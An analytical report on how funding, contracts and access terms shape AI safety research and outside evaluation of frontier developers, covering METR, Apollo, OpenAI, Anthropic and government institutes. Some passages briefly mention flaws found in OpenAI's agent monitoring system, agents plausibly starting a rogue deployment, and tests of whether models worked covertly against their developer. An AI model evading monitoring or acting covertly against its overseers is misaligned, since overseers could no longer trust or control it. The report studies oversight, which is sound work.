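Companies also fund researchers they don't employ. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences on AI in general, not only safety. It counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as industry, so the "Big Tech" in its title includes many other companies. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

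For 2018 to 2022, they compared three groups:

| | Company funding | Other funding | No funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| Papers with "high citation impact" | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Average age of the works they cite | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

Company-funded papers are clearly cited more, with a median about twice that of papers with other funding. The study's other main results are weaker than they sound.

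The percentages for high impact are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 100 if 100 of its papers have at least 100 citations each. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number favours small groups. Suppose two groups are equally well cited, with 10% of papers in each having at least 100 citations and 5% having at least 200. A group of 1,000 papers would have an h-index of 100, or 10% of its papers, while a group of 4,000 would have an h-index of 200, or 5%. Company-funded papers are by far the smallest of the three groups, so part of their advantage on this measure is an artefact of group size.

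Company-funded papers cite one another about 2% more than average, but papers with other funding, and papers with none, favour their own group even more strongly. This does not support the title's claim of greater insularity. The preference for recent work amounts to a difference of about three months in the average age of the works cited. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and take this to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is normally the square of the correlation, which here would be 1.8%.

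Acknowledgements omit much of the support that companies give. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and companies can provide models or computing power instead of money. A company's own staff have little reason to list their employer as a funder, so some of their papers may be in the unfunded group.

### Older ties and missing affiliations

Researchers were already worried about these ties before ChatGPT. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that such funding helps a company look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer individual scientists' questions and find academics receptive to its views. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that most of the computer science faculty in Abdalla and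 Abdalla's data had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money or an award from one. This is a loose test, because an old summer job would count as much as a current grant. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) looked more broadly at industry's share of talent, computing power and publications.

Even a careful count of affiliations can miss some ties. A 2024 article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence left out the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders. Anyone counting printed affiliations would have classed these five as academics. A later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. Casper and colleagues, who point out the omission, were arguing against the article's position, but readers can check the affiliations themselves.

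### Talent, computing power or influence?

High citation counts don't prove distortion, because companies hire strong researchers and own the computing power that many experiments need. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Companies also build tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, that other researchers use and therefore cite.

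Hiring alone could produce a citation gap as large as the one between companies and universities. Suppose star researchers average 200 citations per paper wherever they work, and everyone else averages 10. If stars write 35% of company papers and 6% of university papers, the companies will average 77 citations and the universities 21. The real averages were 78 and 22. Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic, but not for talent or computing power, and found that company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

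The companies' choice of topics is better evidence of an agenda than their citations are, but it may only reflect what companies and outside researchers are each able to do. Alignment research often involves training a large model, which companies are best placed to do, while outsiders can test a finished product for bias.

To separate influence from selection, a study needs to follow researchers before and after a change in what their funder wants, and compare them with similar researchers who depend on that funder less. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, did this for economists. After a list of words flagged by the US government became public in early 2025, economists at universities that relied more on federal funding produced less work using those words on gender, race and the environment, relative to other economists in the United States and Britain.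 Self-censorship seemed to explain the drop better than cancelled grants did. The result was similar when the study excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding, so the drop was not limited to economists who had a grant to lose.

For example, suppose the share of papers on flagged subjects falls from 20% to 15% at universities that depend on federal money, and from 20% to 18% elsewhere. The 2-point fall elsewhere reflects whatever affected all economists, which leaves 3 points to attribute to dependence on the funder. Selection can't easily explain that difference, because the universities relied on federal money before the list existed. However, some economists may have changed only their vocabulary. A public list of unwelcome words is also much blunter than a donor's known tastes, so the effect in AI safety could be a good deal smaller.

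At least one funding change in AI safety could help test whether funders influence researchers' conclusions. When Good Ventures narrowed what it would fund in 2024, some groups depended on it and others didn't, so a study could compare what the two kinds of group published before and after. A lottery would be more reliable, because if a funder drew winners at random from equally good applicants, any later difference between winners' and losers' conclusions would come from the grant or from chance. Developers could allocate free model access in the same way to test whether it makes researchers more lenient. Nobody seems to have run either kind of study in AI safety, and the field has so few organisations that a study could detect only a large effect.

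Even these designs would miss research that companies never publish. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that company scientists generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They know of no published Facebook study of a failed measure against hate speech, though some of the measures the company has tried have presumably failed.

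Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that Meta's researchers had used different standards of proof for good and bad news. A study of the benefits to users' well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 10% of the time. A collaboration on the 2020 US election adjusted its p-values for the number of tests it ran. It therefore treated an apparent 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who left the platform as not significant, although the adjusted value of 0.076 would have met the well-being study's threshold. The adjustment was good practice, but a reader who compared only the published conclusions would have seen benefits and no harm.

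Secrecy also makes a fall in publications hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024, and think the company may be withholding work for competitive reasons. Its influence would seem to be shrinking if measured only by the number of papers.

### What researchers and auditors report

Surveys and interviews can record doubts that never appear in a paper. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The team recruited mainly from attendees of a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. About 71% of the respondents worked in universities and only seven worked in industry.

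Bo and colleagues asked why so little of this research studies people directly, for example through interviews or experiments with users. Respondents rated obstacles on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while worries about careers and about publication scored only around 1. Most respondents therefore seem to have been held back by a lack of resources rather than by these worries.

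The interviews reveal research interests that averages can hide. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to include the questions that mattered to them while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another researcher avoided human studies for fear that theorists would dismiss the results as "woman" research. A bibliometric study would probably count both as researchers with conventional interests.

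Cost can also steer research, even when nobody objects to its conclusions. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. A funder that makes only small grants will therefore fund more computational work, even if it has no preference between methods. One interviewee felt that safety research dominated the conference because "the safety groups have money and presence". But another, who reviews grant applications, saw funders becoming more open to research on AI's social effects.

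Bo and colleagues have all done human studies themselves, and they acknowledge that the people who volunteered for interviews were probably already sympathetic to such research. The survey had seven respondents from industry, too few to support any conclusion about company staff.

The main study of auditors is older and covers audits of algorithms generally, such as hiring software, rather than tests of frontier models. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations and sent a survey to contacts at each organisation. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit, but only 11 as third parties with no contract with the company. Just one of the ten interviews was with a third-party auditor. The study found consensus in favour of mandatory independent audits and public disclosure of the results. Mandatory audits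 would bring auditors business, though many respondents were researchers and advocates who had never carried out an audit.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also describe disputes over two companies that screen job applicants. Pymetrics paid for an audit of its software, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting peer-reviewed paper. Researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed this as a third-party audit. Pymetrics' critics could read the method and see who had written the paper, whereas HireVue's critics accused it of misrepresenting an audit's results and putting the full report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

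Two recent surveys address funding more directly. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026) found that 58% of researchers felt pressure to link their work to generative AI, or to collaborate with AI researchers, in order to stay relevant, advance or secure funding. One respondent wrote that a proposal without generative AI makes its author "irrelevant". The question combined funding with career and relevance, so the 58% can't be attributed to funders alone. It also measured pressure over the choice of topic, and a researcher could give in to that and still be free to reach any conclusion.

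*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which technical problems in AI reliability and security funders should prioritise. It defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, so a specialist most worried about many smaller injustices would have had trouble saying so in the survey.

No survey seems to have measured whether AI safety researchers or company staff hold back findings for fear of losing a funder. A list experiment could measure this without asking anyone to admit it directly. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have left out a finding because a funder might dislike it." If the first half average 1.8 and the second half 2.0, about 20% of respondents have probably left out a finding for this reason.

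The method needs a large sample. If answers typically vary by about one statement, a survey of 93 people would have a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, and a survey of 2,000 would still have a margin of 9 points. A direct anonymous question would need fewer respondents, but people who doubted their anonymity might not answer truthfully. In a field where so many people know each other, a job title and a few years of experience could be enough to identify someone.

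## Contracts and access terms: what outside evaluators may see and publish

A contract can show who had the power to make researchers hold back a finding, even if the researchers may not admit in a survey that they did so. Between 2023 and late 2026, outside evaluators went from testing early versions of models under non-disclosure agreements to working at desks inside the companies. Their right to publish has grown more slowly than their access and still varies a good deal between agreements. Most of the contracts are private, so outsiders know the terms mainly from announcements, which the parties have reason to word favourably, and from leaks, which tend to come from people unhappy with the negotiations.

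### Pilots without commitments

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could act on its own, for instance by acquiring money or copying itself to new computers. The team also tested Claude. It split off from ARC later that year and became METR.

The team worked under non-disclosure agreements and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces ARC's view that judging GPT-4 reliably would have required the version OpenAI deployed and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Without fine-tuning, a test can understate what someone who stole the model could do with it.

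METR did not regard these informal pilots as audits, although the companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access. It worried that people would assume it was watching over the companies and would raise the alarm if necessary, when it had no such role.

In 2024 developers still gave outsiders little access to models before release. Anthropic said that working with METR had taken significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff, and early access increases the risk of leaks about unreleased products. But the effort and risk depend on the kind of access. Letting an outsider retrain a model is hard to arrange, whereas a developer could fairly easily have shared the ordinary connection that customers would soon use, with the safety filters switched off. METR thought that developers' reluctance to share limited evaluation more than its own lack of capacity did.

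Evaluators still depend on developers' invitations for most of this work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026, five of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers publish for anyone to download.

### Reviews of the developers' own reports

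In October 2025 METR published its first review of a risk report Anthropic wrote about its own models. METR lists five such reviews up to November 5, 2026. The reviewers mainly check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions, so a review is worth little unless they see more of the evidence than the public does.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's account of how far AI was automating its research. The reviewers had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced their conclusions, so readers can tell which conclusions they can't check for themselves. They discussed redaction decisions under a separate heading.

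METR gave developers more control in its risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly. This power lets a developer withhold embarrassing facts that aren't trade secrets. However, the four competitors might not have taken part on stricter terms, and METR still reached the unflattering conclusion that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment.

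METR has its own rules on payment and confidentiality. It accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could withdraw this benefit, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the tokens are worth.

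METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The policy covers information about METR's funding and its relationships with developers, as well as the models it examines. Developers would probably not give METR access without a system like this, but the same rules can prevent outsiders from seeing some of the facts they would need to judge METR's independence.

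### Restraint after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in 2026. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building.

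METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to disclose any redactions on their own, which they had been free to do in some earlier evaluations. There was good reason to keep the details secret, since a full account could have helped an attacker, but it is harder to see why readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had removed anything. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

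METR and Redwood also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days because it noticed gaps in the data. It received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

METR and Redwood then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. But they also said their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting was influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

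This is rare direct testimony that a developer's control over future access can affect what evaluators write. The evaluators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, so their testimony isn't evidence that they hid anything serious. No contract clause required this restraint, so better redaction terms alone wouldn't have removed the reason for it, though a legal duty to admit evaluators after an incident might have.

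### The September pledges and Accenture

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him and to give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". The White House accord, which both companies signed later that month, did not specify how outside evaluation should work.

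On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had bought earlier in the year, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who could observe a model during training, talk directly to employees and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

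Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but would like government or a pooled fund to pay in the long run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture may work for other developers, and Anthropic may admit other evaluators. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so a damaging report by Faculty, which Accenture owns, could hurt another part of Accenture.

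Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as money for evaluation capacity, but Accenture describes it as investment in "AI safety", which could include much more. Accenture's share would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture is large enough to afford losing Anthropic as a client, but it presumably expects to earn its investment back, and the obvious customers are AI developers.

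Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that an independent evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially or operationally. Paying Accenture directly fits badly with that standard, as Clubic pointed out. METR meets the financial requirement more easily, but it relies on developers for access and free tokens, which looks like a form of operational dependence.

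In September, evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to The Indian Express, they asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Altman and Amodei had already promised versions of the first two. Protection from retaliation would address the fear that METR and Redwood had described if it stopped developers from punishing an unwelcome report by inviting a different evaluator next time.

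### The dispute over editorial control

Within a month of the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks, whose account appeared in The Indian Express. They said the companies still held this position on October 5. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

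The companies feared that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators work. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Being watched might make it hard for an evaluator to talk frankly with a worried employee. Barring work elsewhere would be damaging in a field with so few evaluators, and it would make companies harder to compare.

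Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

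The anonymous account and the companies' replies are partly compatible. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial covers approval of whole reports but does not rule out extensive redaction. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly include such a clause, and it can be harmless if "confidential" means the design of a product. But to explain why a model is dangerous, an evaluator may need to disclose facts that the developer considers valuable secrets, such as how it trained the model.

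### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced better terms on October 15. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

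Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. The day before, according to Reuters, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The October terms clearly provide for that openness. It is less clear whether METR can interview staff in private or how quickly it may publish.

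Under these terms, METR's team is bound by confidentiality agreements and works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it limits the team's ability to compare notes with colleagues who have seen similar problems elsewhere, which is one of the main advantages of a specialist evaluator.

Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. The highest level, which METR has, adds employee-like access. Anthropic starts newer partners on more limited terms until it knows that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

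That is a reasonable way to build trust with an organisation that has never handled sensitive information. But Anthropic also decides who moves up, so a new evaluator that wants better access has a reason to avoid offending it. The arrangement would be easier to defend if someone outside Anthropic judged whether an evaluator was competent and secure.

The levels also fit poorly with SecureBio's principles. SecureBio does not let developers have organisational or financial control over its assessment work, and it says publicly when its access was inadequate. Yet Anthropic has put SecureBio at the lowest level, where it needs approval to publish, for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an August risk report. The approval requirement may never conflict with SecureBio's principles in practice if Anthropic approves whatever it writes, but if it did, SecureBio would have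 to choose between its principles and its access. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because both have close ties to the AI safety movement. METR refuses company money, but this criticism is about shared assumptions and friendships. Faculty may bring different assumptions because its owner, Accenture, mainly advises companies and governments, but Anthropic pays Faculty. Anthropic could reduce both problems by giving the same access METR has to another evaluator that has different funders and no commercial ties to Anthropic.

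### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" and listed resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers. Each evaluator gets only the part that its task requires, however, and the tasks are quite narrow:

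- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Apollo assesses four claims, among them that training did not encourage models to work covertly against OpenAI, and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.
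- Transluce examines whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover the right behaviour.
- Goodfire studies the inside of models during training and helps OpenAI's researchers to find and fix problems. Those researchers are the main audience for its findings, although it will publish some of them.

Goodfire's role looks more like technical consulting than independent examination. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes the agreements at length, also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests the company values its independence, but an evaluator has an unusual conflict of interest if its client might one day buy it.

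The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. A dash means that the term is unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic, for now | METR takes no fee | –, but Apollo usually charges | – | – |
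| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Employee-like access is the aim, but less than METR's so far | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Inside of models during training |
| Choice of interviewees | Staff encouraged to share information | – | – | OpenAI approves staff, and Apollo can request others | Staff whom OpenAI approves | – |
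| Developer's redaction right | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Anthropic reserves approval of new evaluators' reports | Confidential information, by OpenAI's usual practice | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | No public results on internal-only models | – |
| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to dispute them | – | Major ones, by OpenAI's usual practice | Yes, and to explain their effect | – | – |
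| Duration | – | – | – | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | – |

Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong. It will publish two reports and include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are comparable to METR's at Anthropic, even though Apollo has much less access.

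The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would therefore have to go elsewhere. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

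The confirmation rule has some merit because employees can be wrong, and an evaluator that publishes a rumour about a colleague's project could mislead the public and damage its own credibility. Because Apollo may report a refusal, OpenAI would also face some consequences for refusing unreasonably. The approval of interviewees is harder to justify on these grounds, since Apollo could leave out any claim it heard but couldn't confirm.

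### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Most critics agree that the November agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing." Staff can, for example, mention documents that an evaluator wouldn't otherwise know to request.

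Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an evaluator's team, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed in October.

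Mowshowitz thinks the projects are worthwhile and the evaluators well chosen. His main objection is that none of the evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled that outside evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public commitment.

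OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. An early test of whether the agreements are a first step will come in early 2027, when Transluce intends to return with broader access. For now, "employee-like" is a poor description of the access, because most evaluators study one assigned question and OpenAI decides whom they may talk to.

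OpenAI's narrower idea of an evaluation predates Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence about them. Apollo's four claims fit this definition well. Such a test can be rigorous and can go against the developer. But the developer decides which claims to put forward, so an evaluator who checks only those may miss the most serious problem.

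### How much a redaction can hide

A redaction right does the most damage when readers don't know the developer has used it. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 30. The developer removes the evidence of the problem from 20 of those 30 reports, and removes harmless trade secrets from 35 of the other 70.

If evaluators can't mention redactions, readers see 90 reports with no visible problem, but 20 of them (22%) have a hidden one. If evaluators can mention redactions, readers learn that 35 of the 90 reports are complete and can rely on them. The other 55 have redactions, and 20 of those (36%) have a hidden problem, so readers will also suspect the 35 sound models whose redactions are harmless. If evaluators can also explain how each redaction affects their conclusions, readers can tell the 20 bad cases from the 35 harmless ones. METR has roughly this right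 to explain redactions at Anthropic, and Apollo has it at OpenAI. The evaluators in OpenAI's summer pilot did not have the right to mention redactions.

A developer can also give a misleading impression without removing a conclusion. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

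METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". At 1.97, a year's research takes about six months. A reader of the public sentence might have imagined a factor of 1.3, at which it would take about nine. Anthropic's sentence was accurate, so a rule against false statements would not have caught the problem.

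Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. A confidential review can't offer more than that, but the verdict was still valuable. METR published the 1.97 figure on November 5, although the figure made Anthropic's wording look less informative than it should have been. A developer with a veto could have blocked its publication. But readers who distrust METR can't repeat the calculation from the public report.

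### Secrets, security and small teams

Developers have real reasons to restrict access. Details of how a company trains its models would be valuable to competitors, and details of its safeguards could help attackers. Attackers can also target evaluators, and a small nonprofit will struggle to match the security of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

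These reasons justify some terms better than others. Company laptops that stay in the building protect secrets without affecting what an evaluator concludes, and so do narrow redactions that both sides define in advance. Security is a weaker reason for giving a developer approval over a whole report, because the developer could remove only the sensitive passages. It hardly justifies hiding that a redaction took place, since a note that something is missing reveals almost nothing about the secret.

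Evaluators may also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to answer them well, deliberately or by accident. Google DeepMind has piloted an arrangement under which, its researchers write, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". According to MINT Research, the researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies. The method protects tests of finished models, but an embedded evaluator studying a company's decisions still has to ask people questions.

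Staff numbers limit how much evaluators can use any of these rights. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had at most six working days each on site, or 18 in total. The two researchers in the summer pilot had about 30 in total, and Apollo's team of six will have around 500 over its four months. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

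Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. He told Global Security Mag that small teams tend to find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. But the Frontier Model Forum (2025) observed that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards made their methods inconsistent. With so few candidates, a developer can't easily replace an evaluator it dislikes, but it can give that evaluator a smaller task, a shorter visit or a later start.

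## Government institutes and joint testing: who controls the evaluation

A government can test AI models without charging developers or competing for their business, so a public institute can avoid the financial dependence of evaluators whom developers choose and pay. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of Britain's institute, says that only governments can test for some national-security dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. But the British and American institutes still need a developer's permission to examine a model before release, and they answer to politicians, who can redirect them or stop them from publishing.

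### Budgets, powers and access

The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
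| Legal power to demand a model | No | No | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Usual source of models before release | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Developers, by request or legal demand |
| Who can redirect it | Ministers | The White House and the Commerce Department | The Commission, within limits set by the Act |

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets differ because only some count a $10 million federal loan to the US centre, spread over two years. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report, leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes it and puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. At $1.30 to the pound, Britain's £66 million is about $86 million, which is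 8.6 times the American budget without the loan ($10 million) and 5.7 times the budget with it ($15 million). In six months of 2026, even METR raised commitments worth seven times the US centre's yearly appropriation.

In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An honest but underfunded evaluator may therefore report that a model is safer than it is.

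Government pay also limits hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted them to come to government for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). But someone on a short tour will soon need another job, quite possibly at a developer. Public funding frees the evaluator from needing fees, but its staff still have an incentive to stay on good terms with possible future employers.

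The US centre has had good access by the standards of private evaluators. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, an announcement by the centre's parent agency, NIST. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

All of this depends on developers' consent. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access to a model, but the order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced in November would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency. Testing would then no longer depend on consent, but an intelligence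 agency is likely to publish much less than a civilian one.

### How the American centre went quiet

Even before 2026, the US centre's mission fitted awkwardly with independent testing, because it had to examine companies whose interests it also represented abroad. When the Commerce Secretary renamed the centre in 2025, he made it "industry's primary point of contact" in government and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology (Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*).

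In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down on White House instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the executive order.

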